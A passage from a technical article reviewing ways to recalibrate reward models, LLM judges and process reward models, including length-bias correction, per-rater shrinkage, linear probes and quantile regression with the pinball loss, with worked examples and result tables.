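Multiplying the step scores of a solution leads to similar reversals. A solution with steps scored 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45 and ranks below one with 0.7 and 0.7, whose product is 0.49. If an increasing map sends 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4, the products become 0.32 and 0.25, and the first solution ranks higher. Rankings of solutions with different lengths are especially sensitive to recalibration, because small reductions in every step score compound into a large reduction in the product of a long solution.

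Ranking outputs by their lowest step score avoids this, because the lowest score stays the lowest under an increasing map and the ranking doesn't change. Ranking by the last step's score is also unaffected.

Recalibration can also make the product of step scores meaningless. If each recalibrated score is the probability that the policy will reach a correct final answer from that step, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores would count the same chance of error more than once. The product is appropriate only if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are.

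## Maps that use length, rater or the judge's reasoning

Suppose a reward model gives many answers a score of 3. Half of them are short, and 80% of those are correct. The other half are long, and 50% of those are correct. The best map from the score alone gives all of them a probability of 65%, which is 15 percentage points too low for the short answers and 15 too high for the long ones. A map that also uses length can give each group its own probability.

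The kind of prompt can matter just as much. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-32B choose between two answers and state its confidence in the choice. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.04 on mathematics problems, where the judge was right 96% of the time, and 0.23 on coding problems, where it was right 67% of the time.

### Which inputs can change the ranking

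These maps have the form $p = g(s, z)$, where $s$ is the score and $z$ is the extra input. If $g$ rises with $s$ for every fixed $z$, and all answers to a prompt have the same $z$, the proof for maps from the score alone applies within that prompt, and best-of-N keeps the same answer. Examples of such inputs are the prompt's topic and the person whose ratings the map predicts. The map can still reorder answers to different prompts, so it can correct part of the offset that differs between prompts.

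An input that varies between answers to the same prompt can change their ranking. Take $p = \sigma(s - 0.5L)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $L$ is the length in thousands of characters. A 3,000-character answer with a raw score of 2 gets 0.62, while a 1,000-character answer with a raw score of 1.5 gets 0.73, so the answer with the lower raw score ranks higher.

In practice, the ranking may hardly change. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 ways of correcting judges' scores, some of which could reorder items. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, though the correlation may have changed for individual methods. Reordering helps only if the extra input contains information about quality that the score lacks.

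### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on these methods use "calibration" to mean either removing a bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers, or making probabilities match observed frequencies. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. The 65% map in the first example matches the overall frequency but still overrates long answers, and a reward model with no length bias can have gaps between its scores that are three times too large.

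### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, aim to remove a bias. They assume that the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on the answer's length $|y|$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|).$$

They estimate the bonus from the rewards of other answers of similar length. This takes a set of scored answers but no labels. For each answer, the procedure is:

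1. Take the answers closest to it in length, by default a third of the dataset.
2. Fit a straight line for reward against length, giving the closest answers the most weight.
3. Refit the line a few times with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from it.
4. Subtract the line's value at the answer's own length from its reward.

Suppose the fitted reward is 1.0 at 500 characters and 2.2 at 2,000. A 500-character answer with a reward of 1.8 then gets a corrected reward of 0.8, and a 2,000-character answer with a reward of 2.5 gets 0.3, so their order reverses.

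On RewardBench, this regression raised the average score of 33 Bradley–Terry reward models by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when combined with a fixed penalty per character. Five models got worse under the regression alone, by at most about one point. The average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to choose training pairs for two language models, each with two reward models. Training on these pairs, rather than on pairs chosen with the original rewards, raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 7 to 10 points and made the models' answers 15% to 24% shorter.

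Longer answers may be better, for example because they are more complete. The regression uses only rewards and lengths, so it can't distinguish a length bias from a real difference in quality. Huang and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that the expected difference between two answers' true rewards is zero, whatever their lengths.

They defend the assumption for a broad mix of prompts but accept that it fails for some sets, such as prompts that all ask for concise answers. To fix this, they multiply the correction by an adjustable constant $\gamma$. On RewardBench, the best value was 1.4, more than the full correction, because the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time. They also note that the correction reverses few preferences when a model's rewards are only weakly correlated with length.

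The constant addresses the objection, but choosing it requires labels or prior knowledge, which makes the method less appealing. The small number of reversals is less reassuring, because if longer answers are better on some set of prompts, an accurate reward model's scores will correlate with length there, and the method will change them substantially. The gains on RewardBench are also partly due to the benchmark, since always choosing the shorter answer is right 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions.

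With labels, an engineer can avoid the assumption by fitting

$$\text{logit}\,p = a\,s + d\,L + b.$$

The coefficient $d$ measures how length relates to correctness among answers with the same score. If the reward model already gives length the right weight, $d$ is close to zero and the map preserves real quality differences. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* similarly models a judge's deviations from human ratings as a linear function of chosen features, and reports better accuracy and calibration for six judges on two benchmarks.

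Huang and colleagues did not test whether their corrected rewards give accurate probabilities. Subtracting the length bonus doesn't correct score gaps that are too large overall, so the corrected scores would probably still need temperature scaling.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

People use rating scales differently, so the same answer may get 60 out of 100 from one person and 80 from another who likes it no more. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, predicts the rating that person $j$ gives to an answer with reward $r$ as

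$$\alpha_j\, r + \beta_j.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the rater is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how strongly their ratings respond to the reward. Least squares estimates both for each rater, but the estimates are noisy for raters with few ratings, so PEBS shrinks them towards the population mean.

Let $\hat\theta_j$ be the estimated slope or offset for one rater, $V_j$ its sampling variance, $\bar\theta$ the population mean and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true values between raters. The shrunk estimate is

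$$\omega_j\hat\theta_j + (1-\omega_j)\bar\theta.$$

Its expected squared error is $\omega_j^2 V_j + (1-\omega_j)^2\tau^2$. The first term comes from noise in the rater's own estimate, and the second from treating the rater as average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

To estimate $\tau^2$, Raj's method takes the variance of the fitted values across raters and subtracts the average sampling variance.

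The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated language models' answers from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the offsets have a $\tau^2$ of about 116, and single ratings have a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points. For a person with six ratings, $V_j$ is about $23.5^2/6 = 92$, so the weight is 0.56. If that person's own offset estimate is 20 points above average, PEBS shrinks it to 11 points above average. With 50 ratings, the weight is 0.91 and PEBS shrinks it to 18.

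Raj measured the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings for 1,394 people:

| Map from reward to rating | Error (points) | Change from shared map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the gain comes from giving each rater their own map, and shrinkage adds a little more. Shrunk offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrunk slopes alone reduced it by only 0.7%. The gain from offsets appears even with shuffled rewards, so it comes from knowing how generous each rater is. The total gain fell to 5.9% when the test ratings came from conversations that the fit hadn't used.

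The error fell by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, but by only 0.5% on MultiPref, whose preferences use a five-point scale. PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to do better than the shared map, and it made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM raters. It does the most harm to predictions for people with unusual scales and few ratings, because it treats them as nearly average.

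*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each grading rubric and found the results unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses Bayesian priors that favour a slope near 1 and an offset near 0. When data are scarce, these priors pull the map towards leaving scores unchanged, rather than towards a population average.

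When one person compares several answers, the rater is the same for all of them, so a positive slope can't change their order. One of the 1,394 shrunk slopes was slightly negative, but the shared map and PEBS both had 68.34% accuracy on preference pairs.

PEBS removes the bias that comes from each rater's use of the scale. Raj reports no ECE, so the evidence on probabilities is indirect. Log loss on held-out preference pairs fell by 5.7%, although the typical pair hardly changed. Raj links this gain to raters with unusual offsets, but in the Bradley–Terry formula a rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two answers. The gain must come from the slopes, which act like a separate inverse temperature for each rater.

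### Regression on the judge's explanation

A language model judge often writes an explanation before giving its score, and the explanation may contain information that the score leaves out. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (*Quantitative LLM Judges*, 2025) convert the explanation $e$ into a vector $\phi(e)$, taken from the judge's final layer. They leave the judge unchanged and fit a regression that predicts human judgments from this vector and the judge's score.

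They propose four versions. Two predict a rating, either as a number or as one of several categories, and two predict which of two answers people prefer. If the judge gives the first answer a probability $q$ of being better, the basic preference version is

$$\text{logit}\,p = \theta\cdot\phi(e) + a\,\text{logit}\,q + c.$$

This is Platt scaling on log-odds with an added term for the explanation. The explanation vector has 4,096 entries, so the fit penalizes large coefficients, and cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty. In the other preference version, the judge assesses each answer separately, and the fit uses the difference between the two explanation vectors.

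On human ratings of summaries from 1 to 7, a regression trained on 859 examples lowered the mean squared error of the judge Prometheus from 6.35 to 2.63. The judge's explanations probably contributed little to this improvement. With the best slope and offset, any prediction has a mean squared error of $\text{Var}(y)(1-\rho^2)$, where $y$ is the human rating and $\rho$ is the prediction's correlation with it. The correlation was 0.317 for the judge's raw score and 0.323 for the regression, so fitting a slope and an offset to the raw score alone could have reached an error of about 2.64. The rank correlation fell slightly, from 0.315 for the raw score to 0.292 for the regression.

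The explanations were more useful on Offset Bias, a dataset that pairs good answers with fluent but flawed ones. Using separate assessments of the two answers and 680 training pairs, the regression raised accuracy from 65% to 78% for Prometheus and from 62% to 80% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. An increasing map from the score couldn't have done this, because the gain comes from reversing the judge's preferences. But on Nectar, a dataset of rankings by GPT-4, the same version was less accurate with the Llama judge than asking that judge to compare the answers directly (64% versus 71%).

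The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), finds the method competitive with *TRACT* (Chiang and Lee, 2025), which fine-tunes the judge itself with a loss that treats scores as numbers.

The Offset Bias result is evidence that the regression can reduce a bias towards fluent answers. It is less clear whether the regression's probabilities match observed frequencies. The preference versions minimize log loss, which should favour calibrated probabilities on similar data, but Sahoo and colleagues report accuracy, squared error and correlations rather than ECE.

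### Reading confidence from hidden states

Of the four methods, only the linear probes of Radharapu and colleagues were directly tested for whether their probabilities match observed frequencies. A linear probe is a single linear layer applied to a model's hidden state. The judge reasons about two answers and picks one. The probe then uses the hidden state at the last token, taken from a layer near the middle of the network, to predict whether the choice is right. Other methods use hidden states to predict quantiles instead of a single probability.

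The probe is trained to minimize the Brier score on 4,000 labelled comparisons, half about correctness and half about human preference. Its output is clipped to between 0 and 1. The table compares the ECE of the probe, the judge's stated confidence, and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority. The training examples come from PPE, and the probe was not trained on the other two benchmarks.

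| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Share of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, PPE correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama-70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama-70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen-32B, PPE correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen-32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen-32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

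The probe also evened out the differences between kinds of prompts. For Qwen-32B, its ECE was 0.03 on mathematics and 0.04 on coding.

On RewardBench, the probe's confidence was too low. Radharapu and colleagues call this conservative and see it as an advantage where false positives are harmful. The low confidence also looks like the base-rate problem that affects Platt scaling. The judges were right 86% of the time on average on RewardBench but only 58% to 79% on the parts of PPE, so a probe fitted on PPE would tend to underestimate their accuracy on RewardBench.

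The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on 4,000 labels while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. On JudgeBench, the probe separated right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.58 for Llama-70B and 0.71 against 0.69 for Qwen-32B. Much of the improvement in ECE there could therefore come from better-scaled confidence values, which Platt scaling of the stated confidence might also provide.

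Radharapu and colleagues did not test whether the probe corrects for biases such as a preference for long answers. The probe could learn to assign low confidence when a judge prefers a long, wrong answer. That would not change the judge's choice unless the user reversed verdicts with an estimated probability of being right below one half.

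## Quantile regression on process reward models

Partial solutions that look alike to a process reward model (PRM) can have very different success probabilities, and a single predicted probability does not show this spread. Park and colleagues therefore fine-tune a PRM to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. If the 10% quantile for a partial solution is 0.3, about nine in ten of the partial solutions that look like it to the PRM have a success probability above 0.3. An engineer who wants to avoid overestimates can use the 10% quantile, for instance to decide how many more solutions to sample.

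In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) instead used quantile regression to train a preference reward model from the start.

### The pinball loss

Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It replaces the squared error with the pinball loss, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For a target $p$, a prediction $r$ and a quantile level $\beta$, the loss is

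$$L_\beta(r,p) = \beta\,\max(0,\;p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\;r-p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is low. At $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

Suppose five partial solutions look identical to the model and have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The model has to make the same prediction for all five. The average loss for some possible predictions is:

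| Prediction | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.044** | 0.220 | 0.396 |
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.256 |
| 0.6 | 0.154 | **0.130** | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.180 | **0.036** |

The best predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the five values. Minimizing squared error would instead give their mean, 0.54.

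This works for any distribution. Let $F(r)$ be the fraction of targets below $r$. Raising the prediction by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ costs $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ for each target below it and saves $\beta\varepsilon$ for each target above it, so the average loss changes by

$$\varepsilon\big[(1-\beta)F(r) - \beta(1-F(r))\big] = \varepsilon\,[F(r)-\beta].$$

The loss therefore falls while less than a fraction $\beta$ of the targets lie below $r$, and rises after that.

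### The target has to be a success probability

The pinball loss can't turn right-or-wrong labels into probabilities. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $q$ and the label is 1 or 0. The expected loss of predicting $r$ is

$$q\,\beta\,(1-r) + (1-q)(1-\beta)\,r = q\beta + r\,(1-\beta-q).$$

The expected loss is a straight line in $r$, so its minimum is at one of the ends. The best prediction is 0 if $q$ is below $1-\beta$ and 1 if it is above. At $\beta = 0.5$, answers with a 55% and a 95% chance of being correct both get a prediction of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the prediction is 1 only if $q$ exceeds 0.9. An outcome verifier trained this way would be a classifier with a fixed threshold.

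Unlike a finished answer, a partial solution can have any success probability between 0 and 1, and rollouts can estimate it. Park and colleagues note that their approach depends on this. An engineer could also apply the approach to an unsolved problem, which is a partial solution with no steps, but not to a finished answer.

### How the method works

Park and colleagues adapt the PRM to one policy at a time, because the labels describe that policy's chances:

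1. Draw 500 questions at random from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems.
2. Have the policy write eight solutions to each question, with a sampling temperature of 0.7.
3. Cut each solution after every step. From each of these partial solutions, have the policy write eight rollouts, and use the fraction that reach the correct answer as the label.
4. Replace the PRM's output layer with one that has three outputs, each passed through a sigmoid.
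5. Fine-tune the PRM to minimize the pinball loss, averaged over the three quantile levels.

Collecting the labels takes far more computation than fitting a map with two parameters. Park and colleagues mention that solutions typically have 20 steps or more. At 20 steps each, the 4,000 solutions contain 80,000 partial solutions and need 640,000 rollouts for each policy.

The original output layer has one weight vector for the "good" token and one for the "bad" token, and the PRM's score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. Each of the new layer's three outputs starts with the difference between these two weight vectors. All three quantiles therefore equal the raw score before training, and training only has to correct and separate them.

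The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves a network's weight matrices unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Here the corrections have rank 2, so correcting a 3,584-by-3,584 matrix takes about 14,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Park and colleagues add them to the query and value matrices, which are part of the attention mechanism, in every fourth layer. The paper's introduction describes training only the output layer, but the appendix shows that the rest of the network changes too. The original weights are kept, so the raw score remains available.

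### Errors before and after

Park and colleagues tested the method on MATH500 and on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the recalibrated score was the predicted median. Each cell gives the error before and after:

| Policy and test set | Brier score | ECE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.279 → 0.184 |
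| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.237 → 0.188 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.155 → 0.146 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.098 → 0.123 |
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.131 → 0.109 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.110 → 0.113 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.492 → 0.131 |
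| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.458 → 0.399 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, AIME | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.394 → 0.289 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.389 → 0.283 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.361 → 0.157 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 |

The Brier score and ECE fell in every row. On MATH500, the improvement was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, the policy whose success the raw scores overestimated most, and smallest for the two Qwen-2.5 policies.

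ACE rose for two policies on MATH500, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. ACE could rise while ECE falls if a few bins with few cases have large gaps. But the ACE values before recalibration look wrong. They match the ECE to four decimal places for all six policies on MATH500, which is very unlikely when bins hold different numbers of cases. If someone copied the ECE into the ACE column by mistake, the true ACE may not have risen.

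The recalibrated scores still have an ECE between 0.086 and 0.152 on MATH500, even though its problems are similar to those used for the fit. Park and colleagues describe the remaining errors as centred on roughly zero, but their positive Brier scores show that overestimates still account for 61% to 84% of the squared error, depending on the policy.

### AIME errors against a prediction of zero

The results on AIME look better than those on MATH500, although the fit used no AIME problems. This is partly because the policies almost always fail on AIME, so predicting zero is nearly right. The ECE of always predicting zero equals the average success probability, which should be close to the policy's accuracy in a single attempt because the policy wrote the partial solutions itself. The two won't match exactly, because longer solutions contribute more partial solutions.

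| Policy | ECE on AIME if every prediction is 0 (approx.) | ECE of the recalibrated PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.093 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.141 | 0.069 |

The recalibrated PRM is clearly better than a constant prediction of zero only for R1-Qwen-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is probably worse by the Brier score too. The Brier score of a constant zero is the average squared success rate, which can't exceed the average success rate, so it is at most about 0.027. The recalibrated PRM has a Brier score of 0.041.

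The PRM's input did not label the AIME problems as harder, so it had to infer this from the text in order to lower its predictions. Before recalibration it failed to do so, and its raw scores had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.51. The AIME results are therefore good evidence that the recalibrated PRM can tell hard problems from easier ones, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a promising partial solution to an AIME problem from a hopeless one.

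### Comparison with maps from the score alone

On both test sets, quantile regression had a lower Brier score than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which Park and colleagues fitted to the score alone. Its advantage was largest for weak policies and on AIME. The other two PRMs they tried, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, gave similar results. ReasonEval's raw scores were already fairly well calibrated, but the Qwen PRM was the best of the three after fine-tuning. Raw calibration is therefore a poor guide to which PRM to recalibrate.

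Temperature scaling is a weak baseline on AIME because it can't move an overconfident score below 0.5. Platt scaling can, but Park and colleagues didn't include it as a baseline.

Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on visual reasoning problems while testing their own method. They trained a PRM on 80% of a dataset of labelled steps and used the other 20% for recalibration, with 16 rollouts per label. They tested on 1,000 partial solutions from each of four benchmarks, and the table gives averages over the benchmarks. The last column is best-of-16 accuracy when answers are selected by recalibrated score.

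| Method | Brier score | ECE | ACE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.173 | 56.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 | 0.255 | 55.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 0.259 | 54.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 | 0.271 | 54.4% |
| No recalibration, PRM trained on all the data | 0.209 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 55.0% |

Quantile regression was again the best of the four recalibration methods, this time in an implementation by independent researchers. The other three methods, which are maps from the score, had larger errors than a PRM without recalibration. That PRM had more training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but a likely cause of the larger errors is that the benchmark problems differed from the recalibration problems. The recalibration data included charts, documents and everyday pictures, while three of the four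 benchmarks focus on mathematics. The three methods overestimated success on all four benchmarks.

### Inputs or loss

Neither comparison shows that the pinball loss caused the improvement. A map from the score receives one number for each partial solution, while the fine-tuned PRM receives the whole text. Fine-tuning can also adjust the network to extract useful information from that text, such as that geometry problems are harder for this policy or that early steps are less certain. Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to this access to context. The Brier score also rewards any gain in resolution, so a method with more inputs can score better even if its probabilities are no better calibrated.

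An engineer could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the same PRM twice on the same labels, once with the pinball loss and once with log loss. Neither Park and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues ran this test.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports the closest test, which kept the pinball loss but removed the fine-tuning. As a baseline for their own method, Ma and colleagues trained a linear layer on the PRM's unchanged hidden states to predict 11 quantiles. They used the same labelling procedure and the same Qwen PRM as Park and colleagues. The baseline reduced the Brier score by an average of 25% on MATH500 and 47% on AIME, compared with 40% and 83% in Park and colleagues' results. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, the baseline increased the Brier score by 16% on MATH500 and 62% on AIME.

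These results suggest that the pinball loss alone achieves little and that the fine-tuning matters. But the two papers' raw scores differ, although both name the same PRM. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the Brier score before recalibration is 0.352 in one paper and 0.241 in the other.

The linear layer also seems poorly trained. Its Brier score for that policy was 0.231 after recalibration. If the average success rate was close to the 23% measured on MATH500, predicting 0.23 every time would have scored at most 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18. Ma and colleagues' main method scored 0.073 using the same hidden states, so the states contained much more information than the linear layer extracted.

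The linear probes for judges described earlier were trained with the Brier score and had a low ECE on familiar kinds of comparisons without any quantile loss. Most of the improvement for PRMs therefore probably comes from the extra inputs, the fine-tuning and the labels from the right policy. The pinball loss adds lower and upper quantiles, which log loss can't provide, but there is no good evidence that it also gives a better central estimate.

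### The median is not the mean

In theory, the median predicted with the pinball loss should be a worse central estimate for calibration than the mean. The calibrated score for a group of partial solutions is their mean success probability, and the median differs from the mean whenever the distribution is skewed.

Suppose that 60% of similar-looking partial solutions have a success probability of 0.9, and the other 40% contain a hidden mistake and have a success probability of 0. The median is 0.9, but the policy succeeds in 54% of attempts, so a perfectly trained median predictor would overestimate success by 36 percentage points. Its Brier score against the true success probabilities would be 0.324, compared with 0.194 for a prediction of 0.54.

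This may explain part of the overestimation that remained on MATH500. When a policy usually succeeds, most partial solutions have high success probabilities and a minority have very low ones, so the median is above the mean. When a policy usually fails, the median tends to be below the mean. Llama-3.2-1B on AIME fits this pattern, because only 17% of its remaining squared error came from overestimates.

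Log loss doesn't have this problem. It is a proper scoring rule, so the prediction that minimizes it for a group is the group's mean label. Park and colleagues say that log loss leads to the mean only approximately, but the match is exact when the model can output any probability.

The reason for avoiding the mean is practical. When the predicted success probability determines how many solutions to sample, a mean prediction is too high for many individual cases, and those cases get too few samples. This is a good argument for using the 10% quantile to set a sampling budget, but not for reporting the median as a calibrated probability. An engineer who needs both could train a fourth output with log loss, or fit an isotonic map from the median to observed success rates on new questions.

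### Eight rollouts blur the quantiles

The labels are estimates of the success probability. With eight rollouts, each label is one of nine values from 0 to 1. The sampling noise has little effect on a method that predicts the mean, because the errors average out, but it does affect quantile estimates, because the pinball loss fits the spread of the labels, including the noise.

Suppose every partial solution in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.25. There is no spread, so all three quantiles should be 0.25. The number of correct rollouts still varies:

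| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.100 | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.208 | 0.087 | 0.027 |

The chance that no rollout succeeds is $0.75^8 = 0.1001$, just over 10%, so the 10% quantile of the labels is 0. The 90% quantile is 4/8, or 0.5. A perfectly trained model would therefore predict a range from 0 to 0.5, even though the true success probability is fixed at 0.25.

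The 10% quantile of the labels is 0 for every success probability up to 0.25, so the lower output is the same for a partial solution that has no chance of succeeding and one that succeeds a quarter of the time. Similarly, the 90% quantile is 1 for every success probability of 0.75 or more. With 16 rollouts, the 0.25 limit falls to about 0.13.

The median has the same problem near the ends, but to a lesser degree. If the success probability is below 0.083, more than half of the labels are 0, so the median is also 0. Most partial solutions to AIME problems by the weaker policies are probably in this range, which is another reason the recalibrated PRM's predictions for them could be close to zero.

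When success probabilities do vary within a group, the noise adds to that variation. For $N$ rollouts and true success probability $q$,

$$\text{Var}(\text{label}) = \text{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{N}.$$

If the true success probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the labels from eight rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predicted range would be almost 30% too wide.

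Economists have studied the same problem with survey data. *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models* (Hausman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that random noise in the target leaves ordinary linear regression unbiased but biases quantile regression. In one simulation with 100,000 observations, the true effect of an input was 1.11 on the 10% quantile of the target and 2.46 on the 90% quantile. With added noise of variance 4, the estimates averaged 1.26 and 2.25, and with variance 16, they averaged 1.37 and 2.11. The estimated effect on the median stayed within 0.05 of the true value.

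The noise thus made the input's effects on the low and high quantiles look more alike than they were. This suggests that a PRM's predicted ranges may be too wide and too similar across partial solutions. The analogy is imperfect because Hausman and colleagues assume noise that doesn't depend on the true value, whereas rollout noise is largest at a success probability of 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1.

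A test on new partial solutions wouldn't reveal the problem if their labels also came from eight rollouts, because about 10% of those noisy labels would still fall below the predicted 10% quantile, apart from ties at 0. An engineer could check the quantiles by generating several hundred rollouts for each of a few partial solutions. Park and colleagues acknowledge the noise and note that more rollouts would reduce it. The noise usually makes the 10% quantile too low, which wastes samples but doesn't create overconfidence.

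Another remedy is to model the counts directly. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a beta distribution to represent uncertainty about the success probability after $K$ of $N$ rollouts are correct. A prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ gives a posterior with parameters $a+K$ and $b+N-K$. If all success probabilities are equally likely at first ($a=b=1$), two correct rollouts out of eight give a mean of 0.30 and an 80% range from 0.13 to 0.49. If none of the eight are correct, there is still a 10% chance that the success probability is above 0.23.

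Li and colleagues use this idea to train a PRM. Their model predicts a beta distribution for each partial solution, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the observed count under that distribution. The formula accounts for rollout noise separately, so the predicted distribution only has to describe the spread of the success probability. For the group in which every success probability is 0.25, the best fit is a distribution concentrated tightly at 0.25.

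In tests by Qiao and colleagues, however, this PRM was slightly worse calibrated than a standard one trained with log loss on the same data. Its average Brier score was 0.225, compared with 0.209, and its ECE was 0.286, compared with 0.257. A likely reason is that other policies had produced the training labels, since modelling the rollout noise correctly doesn't help when the rollouts come from the wrong policy.

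### The new scores can reorder outputs

The recalibrated score isn't a function of the raw score, so the proof that increasing maps preserve rankings doesn't apply. Before training, all three outputs equal the raw score, so the rankings are identical. Fine-tuning can then move two partial solutions with the same raw score in opposite directions.

The ranking can depend on the chosen quantile. Suppose solution A has a 10% quantile of 0.1 and a median of 0.6, while solution B has 0.4 and 0.5. A ranks higher by the median, but B ranks higher by the 10% quantile. The three predicted quantiles can also be out of order, because the loss doesn't prevent the predicted 10% quantile from exceeding the median.

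In their best-of-N experiments, Park and colleagues therefore used the recalibrated PRM only to decide how many solutions to sample, and used the raw score to choose among them. They say they did this to keep the comparison fair. It also preserves the Qwen PRM's strong ranking, which fine-tuning on only 500 questions could have damaged.

Keeping the raw ranking is less attractive when that ranking is poor. On MATH500, R1-Llama-8B had 67% accuracy with a single attempt, but 53% when ReasonEval's raw scores were used to choose among 64 solutions. Park and colleagues report no best-of-N results using the recalibrated score to rank solutions, so it is unclear whether that score would have done better.

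Qiao and colleagues ranked solutions by the recalibrated scores. With quantile regression, average best-of-16 accuracy was 56.0%, about one percentage point higher than with isotonic regression or no recalibration. These differences are small given that accuracy on a single benchmark varied by up to about one point between training runs. The gain could also come from training on labels from the policy used in the test.

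The other methods also differ from each other in accuracy, even though temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two step scores. This happens because Qiao and colleagues score a solution by the average of its step scores, and an increasing map can change the order of averages or products. An engineer who wants to rank solutions by recalibrated scores should therefore test the scores on labelled solutions first, using the same rule for combining steps.

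## From a few quantiles to a whole distribution

The three quantiles that Park and colleagues predict can cross, meaning that a lower quantile gets a higher value than an upper one. The model also predicts only the quantile levels chosen before training, so an engineer who later wants the 5% quantile has to retrain it.

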